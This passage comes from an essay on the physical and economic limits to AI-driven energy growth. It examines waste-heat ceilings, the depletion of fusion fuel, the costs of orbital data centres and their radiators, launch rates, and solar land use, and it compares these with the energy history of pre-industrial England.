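| 0.59 | 7 | 15 |

At Binder's rates, an economy that relied on fusion or other fuels could create a serious heat problem within 7 to 13 years of reaching full speed. It would have to switch to sunlight, move some of its industry off the planet or slow down.

Nachtrieb and Smith's best-known limit is much more extreme. They calculate that if energy use grew at 0.15 a year, waste heat would make the Earth hot enough to boil water in 67 years. This applies AI's growth rate to all of the world's energy use, although data centres use only a tiny part of it. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. If only that use grew at 0.15 a year, it would take 39 years to match the world's present energy use and about 106 years to reach the boiling point. Their simulation does treat AI separately, and in it solar panels cover the Earth's land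 by about 2100.

The simulation also keeps growth rates constant, so expensive energy never leads anyone to use less. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that higher prices and better efficiency could slow AI's growth before it reached these limits. Their work is useful for calculating what constant growth would mean, but it is poor evidence that growth will stay constant. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from their conclusion that collecting solar power in space is the obvious next step.

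Growth can exhaust even an enormous stock, as Jevons feared with coal. Seawater contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, and by one estimate there is enough to supply today's energy use for 25 billion years. If energy use grew continuously at a rate of 15% a year, the deuterium would run out in about 147 years. The heat from using it would make the Earth uninhabitable long before then.

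### Computing and collecting power in space

Several companies want to avoid limits on power and sites by putting data centres in orbit. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has asked US regulators for permission to launch a constellation of them. In a suitable orbit, a panel receives about 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre almost all the time, nearly seven times the average on sunny ground. At 25% efficiency, generating one gigawatt would take about three square kilometres of panels and hardly any batteries.

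A satellite has to radiate all its heat because space has no air or water to carry it away. The free cooling that Nachtrieb and Smith mention as another attraction of space would therefore require large radiators. A radiator at 60°C gives off about 1,250 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 0.8 square kilometres of them.

Launch costs probably matter more. If the satellites weigh 25 kilograms per kilowatt, including servers, panels and radiators, one gigawatt of satellites would weigh 25,000 tonnes. At $1,500 a kilogram, launching them would cost $37.5 billion, almost as much as a whole data centre on the ground. At $200 a kilogram, it would cost $5 billion, while a gas plant for the same data centre would cost about $3.3 billion before fuel. A company facing a seven-year wait for a grid connection might well accept that difference.

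Rockets could then become the next slow input. Launching 50 gigawatts of orbital data centres a year, about as much capacity as the world is forecast to add in 2027, would take 12,500 flights carrying 100 tonnes each, or 34 a day. These data centres would also need as many chips as those on Earth, and failed chips would be hard to replace.

Computing in orbit would also avoid the heat limit, because the satellites would radiate their waste heat into space. Beaming solar power down from orbit would not avoid it, because all the energy that arrived would end up as heat on Earth.

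The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts. If machines could collect all of it, energy use could double another 31 times. Growth after that would require other stars. Even if a civilisation spread at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate would have to keep falling.

### A larger flow than the organic economy's

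A solar-powered economy would run on each year's sunlight, as England's did before coal. But it would capture far more of it, because a panel turns over 50 times as large a share of the sunlight it receives into usable energy as Wrigley estimates plants do. Panels can also stand in deserts where neither wheat nor trees would grow, so they don't have to compete with food for land.

Wrigley's figures imply that England and Wales used roughly 25 times as much energy in the 1850s as in the 1560s, or between four and five doublings in three centuries. Covering a tenth of the world's land with solar panels would allow about as many more doublings from today's much higher level. That growth would take over a century at 3% a year, but less than six years at Binder's fastest rate with construction lags.

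Shortages of copper and oil would probably cause delays and higher costs long before sunlight ran short, because people can replace both, but only slowly. Land and waste heat are closer to fixed limits. Once solar panels covered all the land people were willing to use for them, energy use on Earth could hardly grow without adding heat, and output could keep growing only if people got more from each joule.
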